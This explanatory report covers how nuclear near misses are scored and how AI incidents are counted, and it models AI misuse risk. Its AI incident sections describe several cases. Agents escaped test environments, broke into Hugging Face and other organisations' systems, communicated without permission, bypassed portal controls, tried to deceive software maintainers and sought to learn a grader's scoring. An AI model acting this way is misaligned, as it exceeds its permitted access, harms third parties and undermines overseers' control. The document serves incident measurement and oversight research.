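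The finding on deaths is weaker evidence against Heinrich than it looks, because a very noisy measure can't correlate strongly with anything. If only 4 percent of the variation in injury rates reflects real differences in safety, their correlation with deaths could not exceed about 0.2, even if the same conditions caused both. The study shows that a company can't use its injury rate to track the risk of a death, but minor and fatal accidents may still share causes. For example, a worker who falls off a scaffold may be bruised or killed, depending on the height, so a company can learn how to prevent fatal falls by studying minor ones.

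### How the nuclear regulator scores a near miss

In September 1977, a relief valve at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio opened nine times and then stuck open, but the reactor was not damaged. In March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the reactor lost cooling water, and part of its core melted. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set up its Accident Sequence Precursor Program that year to look for events like the one at Davis-Besse, work that a committee of outside experts had recommended in 1978.

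The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains the method. Plant owners have to report certain faults and emergency shutdowns. Engineers at Idaho National Laboratory read each report and look for complicated shutdowns, losses of outside power, failures of safety equipment and anything else that, in their experience, could have led to core damage. They screen out about 85 percent of the reports.

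NRC's analysts examine the rest. Sometimes a simple calculation with pessimistic assumptions is enough to dismiss an event. Otherwise they use a computer model of that particular plant, which contains the sequences of failures that would end in core damage and a probability for each failure. According to Newswise's *Watching Trends*, the probabilities come from experience at all American plants. If pumps of one type had failed to start in 5 of 1,000 attempts, for example, the model would use 0.5 percent.

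The analyst then changes the model to match the event. She marks whatever failed as failed, leaves everything else at its usual probability of failure, and allows for repairs the crew could have made in time. The result is the *conditional core damage probability*, the chance that core damage would have followed, given what had already happened.

A simplified example shows how much the details matter. A storm cuts off a plant's outside power. Either of two emergency generators can run the cooling pumps, and each fails one time in 50. If both fail, the crew has a nine-in-ten chance of restoring power before the core overheats. The chance of core damage is

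1/50 × 1/50 × 1/10 = 1 in 25,000

If one generator is out for maintenance when the storm comes, the first factor drops out of the calculation and the chance is 1 in 500. The NRC gave that score to a 1996 event at the Catawba plant in South Carolina, which lost outside power during a storm while an emergency generator was unavailable.

Some faults come to light before anything has called on the broken equipment. In these cases the analyst calculates how much the fault raised the chance of core damage while it lasted:

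increase = duration × yearly rate of events that need the equipment × added chance of core damage in each

For example, a pump might be broken for three months. If an event that requires the pump happens once in 50 years on average, and not having it during such an event adds a one-in-1,000 chance of core damage, the broken pump raises the probability of core damage by 0.25 × 0.02 × 0.001, or 5 in a million.

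NRC sorts events by these probabilities. The table shows its thresholds and the event counts for the ten years that NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) covers.

| Chance of core damage | NRC's term | Events, 2015–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 in 1,000,000 | Precursor | 74 |
| At least 1 in 10,000 | Important precursor | 2 |
| At least 1 in 1,000 | Significant precursor | 0 |

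Each row includes the rows below it. In 2024, owners filed 165 reports, 24 of them went to the analysts, and nine were precursors. A tenth precursor came from an inspection. For events that shut a reactor down, the lowest threshold can be higher than one in a million. A transformer fire at the Waterford plant in Louisiana that year scored 6 in a million, but the threshold for that plant was 18 in a million, so NRC did not count it as a precursor.

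The last significant precursor was also at Davis-Besse, in 2002. Leaks from cracked nozzles had corroded the steel lid of the reactor vessel. If the lid had given way, the emergency system would have had to collect the escaping water from a sump and pump it back over the core. But debris might have clogged the sump's screen, and the pumps might have failed. The NRC analysed these faults together and put the chance of core damage at 6 in 1,000, a risk that an injury rate would not have measured.

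Davis-Besse had three significant precursors in 1977, its first year of operation, and four of the 16 at American reactors since the start of 1980. This is some evidence that a severe near miss indicates lasting problems at a plant, although one striking case is easy to find in hindsight.

### Adding up the near misses

If a near miss at a nuclear reactor had a one-in-500 chance of leading to core damage, analysts can count it as 1/500 of an accident. They can then estimate how often to expect accidents by adding up these fractions over many events and dividing by exposure, such as years of reactor operation. Testers who use importance sampling similarly count each failure they provoke as a small fraction of a real one.

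Suppose an invented group of reactors runs for a total of 100 reactor-years and has three precursors. The first is a relief valve that doesn't open from the control room. Its score comes from a real fault at the South Texas plant in October 2024, which NRC's *Condition Prohibited by Technical Specifications and Potential Loss of Safety Function* (2025) analyses. The second is the storm with both generators available. The third is the Davis-Besse event of 2002.

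| Event | Chance of core damage, per million | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Relief valve doesn't open | 3 | 0.05% |
| Storm cuts off outside power | 40 | 0.7% |
| Corroded lid and doubtful emergency cooling | 6,000 | 99.3% |
| Total | 6,043 | 100% |

Dividing the total by 100 gives about 60 in a million per reactor-year, or one damaged core in roughly 16,500 reactor-years. Without the corroded lid, the number of precursors would fall only from 3 to 2, but the estimated risk would be 140 times lower. Twenty more faulty valves would raise the number of precursors from 3 to 23 but the estimated risk by only 1 percent.

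The real figures are less extreme but follow the same pattern. The NRC adds up the risk from its precursors in a yearly index, and two of the 74 events from 2015 to 2024 made up about 65 percent of the total. On average, each of those two carried about 67 times as much risk as one of the others. Someone who tracked only the number of precursors would have missed this difference.

The sum therefore depends heavily on one or two estimates. If the analysts overestimated the risk from the corroded lid threefold, the rate in the example should be about 20 in a million per reactor-year instead of 60.

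### Fewer precursors, and a goal of none

American nuclear plants had more than 30 significant precursors in the 1970s, 12 in the 1980s, 3 in the 1990s and 1 in the 2000s. Changes in method may explain some of this fall, since the NRC introduced its current style of screening in 1988 and has revised the criteria several times. But they can't easily explain all of such a large drop, especially since the number of reactors was growing for much of the period.

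Milder precursors have become rarer too. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2018 Annual Report* (2019) counted 138 over the ten years to 2018. There were 74 in the ten years to 2024, the fewest in any decade of the programme. Owners also filed 165 reports in 2024, down from 300 to 400 a year in the late 2010s. That could mean fewer faults or less reporting of them.

Over the latest decade, NRC found no trend in the number of precursors or in their total risk. It took this as an indication that the owners' risk management and its own oversight remain effective. The lack of a trend is weak support for that claim, because it doesn't show what would have happened with less oversight, and 74 precursors are too few to reveal a moderate change. If we split them between two halves of the decade, the second half would need about 60 percent more than the first for the difference to be statistically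 significant. Failures of emergency generators do look worrying. They occurred in 16 of the precursors from 2022 to 2024, which equals the highest three-year total in the programme's history.

Small numbers can also produce alarming trends. NRC's *Results, Trends, and Insights of the Accident Sequence Precursor Program*, from around 2013, counted one important precursor between 2003 and 2009 and seven between 2010 and 2012, a statistically significant rise. None followed in the next six years. The counts alone can't show whether the rise was a chance cluster or had causes that NRC and the owners then fixed.

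The same document sets out a safety goal of zero significant precursors a year, which NRC reported to Congress. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, a description updated in July 2025, confirms that these events still feed into a performance goal in the agency's budget reports. NRC would miss the goal of zero if there were another event like the one at Davis-Besse in 2002, even without an accident. The goal therefore addresses the US Office of Management and Budget's complaint about programmes that pass every year until disaster strikes.

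The goal has become less informative because plants keep meeting it. NRC told Congress that no event at a commercial nuclear plant met the criteria for an "abnormal occurrence" in fiscal year 2025. Those criteria include significant precursors, so the country has now gone more than 23 years without one. By the rule of three, that record is still consistent with a rate of about one significant precursor every eight years nationwide. To detect a change sooner, NRC has to track milder events, although each of them is further from an accident.

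The goal also gives NRC an interest in the scores its own analysts calculate. There is some protection against bias, because the analysts work in NRC's research office, separately from the staff who license plants, a second analyst checks every evaluation, and the final reports are public. Plant owners get 30 days to comment on a precursor, but they also have reasons to prefer a low score.

### What the model leaves out

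Critics of this method can object that the score is only as reliable as the model. Most of NRC's plant models still leave out fires and floods that start inside the plant, so analysts have to judge those risks separately and can seldom put an exact number on them. When a valve failed at Browns Ferry in Alabama in 2010, NRC put the added risk at 7 in 10,000. Nearly all of that risk came from what would have happened in a fire, so an analyst who relied on a model without fires would have judged the fault to be minor.

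The NRC added earthquakes to all its models by the end of 2017 and high winds by 2020. The same broken pump can score higher after such an addition, so some of the movement in the index may come from improvements to the model.

Defenders can reply that a rough score is good enough for most purposes. The corroded lid scored 2,000 times higher than the South Texas valve, so even a tenfold error in each estimate would not reverse their order. Errors that stay the same from year to year also don't change the trend, though neither argument supports the threshold claim.

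A more technical objection is that adding up near misses can count the same risk twice. NRC counts an event that affects two reactors at one site once for each reactor. That is reasonable if both were in danger, but it makes one faulty part look like two pieces of evidence. The sum can also include the same accident twice. For example, a plant might have a single generator that is broken 1 percent of the time, and storms that cut off outside power once every ten years. If a storm during a generator failure causes core damage, that should happen once in 1,000 years. Over those 1,000 years, about 100 storms each score 1 percent, which adds up to one expected accident. The generator is also broken for a total of ten years, with a 10 percent risk of a storm each year, which adds up to another, so the near misses imply two expected accidents when the true number is one.

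An analyst can avoid this by adding up only the storms or only the broken generators. NRC's procedures deal with some other cases. For instance, when a reactor shuts down while equipment is broken, analysts use the higher of the two scores instead of adding them.

Some omissions make the sum too low instead. Owners don't usually have to report that one pump has failed when others can do its job, so analysts may not learn that two pieces of equipment were broken at the same time. The programme also excludes security events, so its index would not rise if the danger of sabotage grew.

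The hardest objection is that the scores leave out any accident sequence that nobody thought to put in the model. NRC's best reply is that real events reveal such gaps. In January 2012, the Byron plant in Illinois lost one phase of its outside power supply, and a design weakness meant that operators had to connect the emergency power themselves. NRC scored the event at one in 10,000 and sent all plants a bulletin about the weakness. Analysts use discoveries like this to correct the models. But the method works only for accidents that sometimes begin and then stop, because a type of accident that always ran to completion would leave no near misses to learn from.

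### Which events are worth counting?

A minor event is informative about a catastrophe if it lies on a path that could lead there and if someone can estimate how much further it had to go. The examples in this section differ on both points:

| Event | On a path to the catastrophe? | How well can anyone estimate how close it came? |
|---|---|---|
| A refinery worker trips on the stairs | No | There is nothing to estimate |
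| Flammable liquid leaks at a refinery | Yes | Roughly, from the size of the leak and what was nearby |
| A nuclear plant loses outside power | Yes | Within the limits of the plant model |

The first condition determines whether an event is counted, and the second determines how much weight it gets. Without the second, a thousand small leaks could outweigh one large leak that nearly ignited. The NRC can meet the second condition because reactors are built to known designs and engineers have decades of data on pumps and valves. An AI agent's escape from its test environment may well meet the first condition, but nobody has a comparable model for estimating how close it came to a catastrophe.

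People can still act on events that they can't use to measure performance. Before the explosion at Esso's Longford gas plant in Australia in 1998, equipment there had once become abnormally cold. The plant had an excellent injury record. Hopkins thinks its managers should have treated the cold as a warning, although one odd event could never have served as a performance indicator. They could have investigated the cause without calculating a rate.

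## What can be learned from counting AI incidents?

Several organisations keep counts of AI incidents. Most of the events they record are scams, fakes and chatbot errors, which do real harm but are seldom steps towards a catastrophe. In 2026 the counts began to include cases that look more like near misses, in which AI agents under test broke into the computer systems of real organisations.

### Counts that come from the news

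The AI Incident Database is a public catalogue of harms involving AI, built from reports that experts and members of the public submit. It recorded 362 incidents for 2025, up 55 percent from 233 in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026). An earlier tally of the same database, in Voice&Data's *What ChatGPT’s presence in AI incident reports signals for safety*, gave 346, which would have been a rise of 48 percent. Late submissions can therefore probably add several percentage points to a year's measured growth.

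More than half of the 346 incidents involved faked voices, videos or images. The catalogue is also very broad. By late September 2026 its numbering had reached 1697. That entry is about a former police officer in California who used a licence-plate reader system to track a woman he was seeing, a serious abuse but one with no bearing on biological weapons or loss of control.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a separate monitor that relies on news reports and uses AI to summarise them. It counted 435 incidents in one month at the start of 2026, more than the AI Incident Database has for all of 2025. Some of the difference may come from duplicates. After Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations, the monitor listed the same break-ins twice, first in an entry dated 30 July, OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security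 Tests* (2026), and again in one dated 1 September, OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026).

In a raw total, a death also counts the same as a botched translation. Researchers at MIT address this by having an AI model rate every incident in the AI Incident Database for 13 kinds of harm, on a scale from negligible to catastrophic. In MIT's *Harm Taxonomy*, "negligible" includes incidents with no reported harm of that type. The scale therefore suits harms that have happened, but a near miss would be rated negligible, the same as a harmless glitch.

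Neither count is adjusted for how much people use the systems. ChatGPT was named in 35 of the 2025 incidents, and Grok, Claude and Gemini in 11 each. If ChatGPT handled four times as many conversations as Claude, it would have been named in fewer incidents per conversation.

### What the law requires and what companies volunteer

Reporting laws could fill some of these gaps, but they are new and mainly cover harm that has already happened. Since January 2026, California has required developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour limit, but only from January 2027. The European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce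 this since August 2026.

Most of the reporting triggers in the California law involve death or injury, but one covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. Lawyers could argue about whether the break-ins of 2026 qualify. The state keeps individual reports confidential and, starting in 2027, will publish only an anonymised summary each year.

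Older laws on personal data apply too. Townsend (2026) reported in *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator* that Spain's data protection agency is investigating a breach in which an AI agent allegedly logged in to a system, found a weakness and reached personal data. But these laws would not cover a break-in that exposed no personal data.

Much of what outsiders know comes from companies that chose to disclose it. On 16 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it would report cases of misalignment, and it has described six, according to Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026). Ten days later, Mills's *Scoop* (2026) reported for Axios that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had documented 44 incidents by the time The Decoder published *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent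 root-cause investigations*. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that Manifold Security, an AI security company, had listed 59 by 30 October.

These totals differ so much partly because they count different things. METR and Manifold list publicly documented cases. The tens of thousands of incidents include failed attempts, and most are not known to have caused harm. That count may also be high because the models were tested so many times. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Probe Tens Of Thousands Of AI Model Security Incidents*, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 tried to escape its test environment in 1.5 percent of runs in which it could not finish the task otherwise. At that rate, a million such runs would produce 15,000 attempts. Without the number of runs, a reader can't tell from the incident count how often models misbehave.

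Manifold also found that the disclosures gave little detail. Only 24 percent fully explained the root cause, and 12 percent identified the exact model and version. Researchers could hardly use such records to compare models.

### The break-ins of 2026

In the most serious public case, in July, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks got out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, gained full control of one and obtained limited private data. They later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

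METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, sent investigators to OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, of which about 1,200 communicated without permission and about 700 joined the attack. This could be counted as one incident or as 700, but treating the 700 as separate failures would exaggerate the evidence, because the agents influenced one another. Of 533 agents active on their shared message board during the attack, more than 90 percent quickly joined in.

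Anthropic then searched its own records and disclosed, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Government Technology's *Anthropic Discloses Three Unauthorized AI Cyber Intrusions* notes that the cases involved production data, malware that a model had uploaded publicly, and a compromised company network.

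In Australia, an OpenAI agent got past the controls on a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and reached non-public files. Nobody found any sign that it had accessed patient records, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Bypassed Australian Medicare Portal Controls to Access Non-Public Files* (2026). OpenAI's agents also interacted in unexpected ways with several US government websites. The company does not class those cases as breaches, so a list that relied on companies' own labels would leave them out.

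More cases have emerged since. *How Cos. Using AI Agents Can Avoid Protected Data Incidents* (Carlson, 2026) mentions an agent that altered another organisation's database, which is worse than reading it. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported in late October that agents had reached Anthropic's business systems through third-party software. Whether an event like that belongs in the same count depends on who sent the agents and whether they had permission. An agent that exceeds its task is a loss of control, whereas an authorised security exercise or a criminal attack is not, though all three may look the same in a headline.

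Some reports are too poorly documented to classify. Bureau of AI's *AI agent swarm reportedly bypassed MFA, stole data* describes an alleged attack on an unnamed company, based on one security expert's television interview, and nobody has independently verified the account.

### Why the latest months look safest

People often learn of these events long after they happen. The table covers the main cases and two others: a UK government test and a September incident in which an OpenAI agent contacted an outside chatbot despite controls meant to prevent it.

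| Event | When it happened | When someone noticed | When it became public | Days from start to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents communicate without permission | From 12 May | Late May | August | At least 81 |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face by 13 July, OpenAI on 19 July | 16 July (OpenAI's role on 21 July) | 5 (10 for OpenAI's role) |
| Claude models break into three organisations | April to July | After 21 July | 30 July | At least 91 for the earliest |
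| OpenAI's agent enters the Medicare portal | 2 July or earlier | By 24 September | 24 September | At least 84 |
| Agents in UK tests act on the live internet | 25–28 July | 28 July | 4 August | 10 |
| OpenAI's agent contacts an outside chatbot | 20 September | Within 15 minutes | By 26 September | 6 at most |

The Medicare date is an inference. OpenAI took 84 days to notify the Australian agency, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security*, and the prime minister revealed the breach on 24 September.

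Disclosure was fastest when somebody noticed the activity as it happened. Hugging Face caught the intruder and announced the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. In Anthropic's cases, neither the company nor the three organisations noticed at the time. Anthropic found them only after OpenAI's announcement prompted it to search old test records.

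In Manifold's list, the median time from an agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days. A delay this long can create a false downward trend. Suppose that 20 incidents happen every month and that, of those still undisclosed, half become public every 70 days. The share that is public after t days is then

share disclosed = 1 − 2^(−t/70)

Someone who counted the incidents at the end of October would find:

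| Month | Incidents that happened | Incidents public by the end of October |
|---|---|---|
| May | 20 | 16 |
| June | 20 | 15 |
| July | 20 | 13 |
| August | 20 | 11 |
| September | 20 | 7 |
| October | 20 | 3 |

Incidents seem to have fallen by about four fifths since May, although nothing has changed. Manifold's actual list has the same gap at the end, with no incidents from October as of 30 October.

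Epidemiologists face the same problem with recent deaths and correct for it by dividing each count by the share of deaths they expect to have been reported so far. About 14 percent of October's incidents would be public by the end of the month, so dividing the 3 public incidents by 0.14 gives about 21, close to the true number. But estimates for recent months are sensitive to small changes in the count, and each additional disclosure would raise October's estimate by about seven. The correction also assumes that delays stay the same, but one company's announcement can lead another to publish several months of cases at once.

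The 70-day median is probably too low as well, because it leaves out incidents that nobody has disclosed yet. An incident from the beginning of September could be on the list only if it became public within 59 days.

### A count with a denominator

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has published one of the few incident counts that can be turned into a rate. In July 2026 its staff gave seven models a cybersecurity challenge and ran it 122 times. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations, in 10 of those runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and deceive its maintainers. A maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

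Ten runs out of 122 is 8.2 percent. If the runs were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval would be about 4 to 15 percent. The average hides large differences between models:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 10–36% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.1–15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0–8% |
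| All | 122 | 10 | 8% | 4–15% |

The overall rate therefore depends on how many of the runs used each model. If AISI had used Mythos 5 for all 122 runs, it might have recorded unsanctioned actions in about 25 of them instead of 10.

The intervals are also too narrow, because the runs were not independent. Most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and used accounts and files it left behind. A single unusual run may have caused several of the others.

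AISI's conditions differed from ordinary use. Its staff deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. The task was hard, and faulty instructions in some runs made it look impossible to complete within the rules. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone. However, agents sometimes overstepped even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly, so the faulty instructions can't fully explain their behaviour.

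OpenAI has some evidence of how much the conditions matter. After the Hugging Face attack, it built a test of how often a model tries to compromise the infrastructure around it, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and standing instructions that ChatGPT uses. One can't simply divide AISI's 8 percent by 100, since the tests and models differ, but one also shouldn't expect 8 percent of customers' agents to attack strangers.

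Anthropic reviewed a much larger set of test runs, 141,006 in which a model could have reached the internet. Six of them were affected, across the three incidents, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. That is about one run in 23,500, a rate roughly 1,900 times lower than AISI's. Much of the gap may come from definitions, since Anthropic looked for access to real organisations' systems, while AISI also counted failed attempts. Two rates are comparable only if they cover the same kinds of events, models and conditions.

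### Could these events be scored like nuclear near misses?

To score the Hugging Face attack the way the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission scores a reactor fault, analysts would need to agree on which further steps would have turned it into a catastrophe and how likely each step was.

People disagree about how serious the attack was. A group of AI agents coordinated a break-in to learn how an automated scorer would grade their test, so one could argue that the attack would have ended once they found out or gave up. One could also argue that agents able to do this for a test score might do the same for a more dangerous goal. Some OpenAI staff reportedly see the attack as a one-off, while the company has called it a warning shot. One of the outside investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that it might be the last such warning.

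Even a modest disagreement about how likely each step is can produce very different scores. Suppose two analysts agree that three more things would have had to go wrong, but one gives each a chance of 1 in 10 and the other 1 in 100. Their scores are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million. For a reactor, the first score would make the event a significant precursor, while the second would barely make it a precursor.

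The safeguards in AI incidents also lack the long failure records that reactor pumps and valves have. In AISI's case, the maintainer refused the malicious code, but one success in one trial rules out only failure rates above 95 percent, with 95 percent confidence. A record built up over years would become outdated as models got better at deceiving people.

Companies could still record the facts that a scoring model would need. The published accounts of three incidents already contain many of them:

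| What to record | Hugging Face, July | AISI's tests, July | OpenAI, 20 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs exposed | Tens of thousands of agents | 122 runs | One training run known to be affected |
| Safeguards that failed | Isolation of the agents from the internet and from each other | Reliance on the models to stay within their task | Network filter and automatic shutdown |
| Safeguards that held | Hugging Face's own detection | General security monitoring and a human reviewer | Monitoring and manual shutdown |
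| Time to detection | 8 days for OpenAI, at most 2 for Hugging Face | Up to 3 days | Within 15 minutes |
| Time from detection to containment | Hugging Face cut access by 13 July, according to Dubach | About an hour | About two and a half hours |

The detection times for Hugging Face run from 11 July, when the agents entered its production systems. OpenAI had an earlier chance in late May, when one of its teams saw agents using an unauthorised message board, but the people who handled a related security problem in July did not know how significant it was. A record of detection times should therefore include when staff first saw a warning sign and when someone with the authority to stop the test understood it.

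The hardest part of an incident record to fill in would be the harm that could have happened. Recorders could start with what the agent could do at the furthest point it reached. An agent that can only read a statistics portal has fewer ways to cause a disaster than one that can change software that thousands of companies install. This would allow a rough ranking of incidents without an estimate of the probability of a catastrophe.

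Someone outside the company also has to check the entries, because a company benefits from a low count. METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones, with access to the models and training data. In the United States, the Cyber Safety Review Board might have taken on some of this work, but the Trump administration cut it in January 2025.

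### Does a rising count mean more danger?

Public counts of AI incidents are rising. This may be because AI is becoming more dangerous, or because people are using it more and getting better at noticing when it goes wrong.

Greater use of AI could explain much of the growth in everyday incidents. If people used AI twice as much in 2025 as in 2024, the 55 percent rise in incidents recorded in the AI Incident Database would mean that incidents per use fell by 22 percent. Better detection clearly explains part of the rise in agent break-ins. Anthropic's three cases became public at the end of July because the company went looking for them, although the first dated from April. As with COVID-19 deaths, the organisations that look hardest for incidents may appear to have the worst record.

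But there is also evidence that the behaviour itself has become worse. OpenAI reviewed the training of one of the models involved in the Hugging Face attack and found that unauthorised communication between agents and attempts to probe their surroundings became more common as training went on. OpenAI applied its monitoring after the fact, so better detection from one month to the next can't easily explain the increase. In the UK institute's later simulated tests, GPT-6 Astra took harmful actions outside its task far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. Both comparisons are narrow, but they are better evidence of growing danger than the number of incidents in the news.

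Companies could make the comparison routine by keeping their logs and searching every quarter's with the same monitor. They would also need to know what share of incidents the monitor catches. An invented example shows why:

| | First quarter | Second quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Agent runs | 1 million | 2 million |
| Incidents found | 10 | 60 |
| Share of incidents the monitor catches | 20% | 60% |
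| Estimated true number | 50 | 100 |
| Estimated rate per million runs | 50 | 50 |

The number of incidents found has risen sixfold, but the estimated rate is unchanged. Engineers could estimate the share of incidents a monitor catches by hiding known examples of misbehaviour in the logs and checking how many it flags, though the monitor may do worse on kinds of misbehaviour that nobody thought to include. Publishing that share would also stop a company from making its record look better by weakening its monitor.

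## Can safety effort be tied to a change in catastrophic risk?

A company with a complete record of its AI incidents would still not know whether its safety work had made a catastrophe less likely. To find out, someone has to trace a safeguard's effect along the results chain to the harm it is meant to prevent. The US Office of Management and Budget expects disaster-prevention programmes to demonstrate this link. Evaluators gather evidence for each step and weigh it as a whole, while risk analysts assign a probability to each step and multiply the probabilities.

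### Making the case without a control group

John Mayne, an adviser on public-sector performance who had worked in Canada's national audit office, promoted *contribution analysis* for programmes that nobody can test with an experiment. ILAC's *Contribution Analysis*, a briefing paper he wrote in 2008, sets out six steps:

1. State the question about cause and effect, and how confident the answer needs to be.
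2. Write out the results chain, with the assumptions behind each link and the other influences that might explain the results.
3. Gather the existing evidence on the results, the assumptions and the other influences.
4. Put the story together and look for its weak links.
5. Collect new evidence on those links, for example by surveying experts or comparing places where the programme ran differently.
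6. Revise the story, and return to the fourth step if it is still weak.

Mayne thinks the question of how much of an outcome a programme caused often has no meaningful answer. He prefers to ask whether it is reasonable to conclude that the programme made a difference. He would say yes if the theory behind the programme is plausible, the staff did what they planned, the expected results followed, and the evaluator has examined other influences and accounted for their contributions.

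Consider again the laboratory that built a filter to stop its chatbot from helping people make biological weapons. The second and third steps might produce this:

| Link | Assumption | Rival explanation or risk | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team's filter checks every request | Engineers keep it on in all products | Some business customers have an exemption | System logs |
| Fewer dangerous requests succeed | The filter recognises what real attackers ask | The model itself has learned to refuse more often | The same test requests with the filter on and off |
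| Attackers go without the help | They have no equally good source | Another model gives them the same answers | Tests of rival models |
| Fewer attacks happen | The help would have made the difference | The attackers would have failed anyway | Laboratory trials and studies of past plots |

Mayne allows evaluators to stop partway along the chain if other research has established the later links. Evaluators of a vaccination programme only need to show that people were vaccinated, because they know from earlier programmes that the vaccine makes people immune. A company can't stop at the second link, because nobody has established that blocking a chatbot's answers prevents attacks.

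### What a comparison adds

Douglas Besharov, a public policy scholar at the University of Maryland, argues for measuring programmes against a counterfactual, because every link in a results chain can turn out as planned for reasons unrelated to the programme.

Suppose 20 percent of the laboratory's dangerous test requests succeeded before it installed the filter and 5 percent succeeded afterwards. The theory is plausible, the filter works, and the expected result followed, but the laboratory also retrained the model that month to refuse such requests. When testers switch off the filter on the retrained model, 6 percent succeed, so the filter accounts for only one of the 15 percentage points. On the old model, the same filter might cut successes from 20 to 7 percent. The size of its effect therefore depends on which other safeguards are already in place.

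Mayne's later work addresses cases like this, in which several causes act together. According to BetterEvaluation's summary, a programme makes a difference if it was a necessary part of a package of causes that together were enough to produce the result. But calling the filter necessary is a counterfactual claim, because it means the package would have failed without the filter. Mayne and Besharov therefore differ mainly over what evidence is good enough. Mayne's method can support the claim that the filter helped, while a comparison also shows how much. The laboratory can run the comparison for the second link, but for the last two it has to rely largely on Mayne's kind of evidence, since it can't randomly assign terrorists to a filtered or an unfiltered chatbot.

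### An event tree for an AI-assisted attack

An *event tree* starts with an event, such as an attempted attack, and branches at each point where something could stop it. Multiplying along the branches gives the expected number of attacks:

extra attacks per year = attempts × chance that the model could help × chance that the safeguards fail × added chance of an attack with that help

The last factor is the difference that the help makes, so attacks that would have succeeded anyway don't count. The values below are invented.

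| Branch | Value |
|---|---|
| Attempts in which someone consults the model | 10 a year |
| The model could supply something they lack | 50% |
| Both of the company's safeguards fail | 1% |
| Added chance of an attack with that help | 2% |

The product is 0.001, or one extra attack every 1,000 years. Without safeguards it would be one every ten years.

The first value is hard to estimate because there are few cases. David Manheim, a researcher quoted in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, thinks the first question to ask about terrorism is "why there is so little of it". Most people don't want to commit it, and those who do rarely have the expertise and resources for a biological attack. AI might increase the number of attempts by making success look more likely, so the first two branches aren't independent.

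The 1 percent assumes that the two safeguards, which each fail 10 percent of the time, fail independently. In practice they may have the same weakness. If engineers trained both the model and its filter on the same list of dangerous topics, one disguised request could get past both. Suppose a fifth of each safeguard's failures have a cause that disables the other too. Each then fails 2 percent of the time from the shared cause and 8 percent of the time on its own:

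chance that both fail = 2% + (8% × 8%) ≈ 2.6%

The expected rate rises to about one extra attack every 380 years, even though each safeguard performs as well as before in separate tests. A third safeguard with the same failure rate would cut joint failures tenfold, to 0.1 percent, if all three were independent, but only to about 2.1 percent if the shared cause disables all three.

Safeguards at different points on the path to an attack are less likely to share a weakness. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the molecular biologist Steph Guerra describes a four-layer strategy: controlling access to information, screening orders for synthetic DNA, detecting misuse early, and responding fast enough to deter attackers. A trick that gets past a chatbot's filter wouldn't normally get past a company that checks DNA orders.

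Guerra's team also found that some open-weight models were about as capable as the most advanced models, and that removing their safeguards was easy and cheap. People stopped by the company's safeguards may therefore get help elsewhere. If 40 percent of them get equally good help from an open-weight model, the safeguards still reduce the risk from the company's own model by a factor of 38, but the total risk falls by a factor of only 2.4, from one extra attack every ten years to one every 24.

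### Where the numbers in AI risk models come from

Researchers have begun to build such models with real estimates. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a list of research priorities from a conference with participants from 11 countries, calls quantitative risk assessment for AI "an important open area of research". The most detailed published attempt is from SaferAI, the French non-profit that also scored companies' safety frameworks. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. For each, they calculated

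expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Risk models can split an attack's chance of success into stages, such as getting into a network and moving through it. This can reveal a bottleneck. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) gives the example of a stage at which attackers seldom succeed without AI. AI could increase the damage much more by making that stage easy than by improving stages that attackers already manage.

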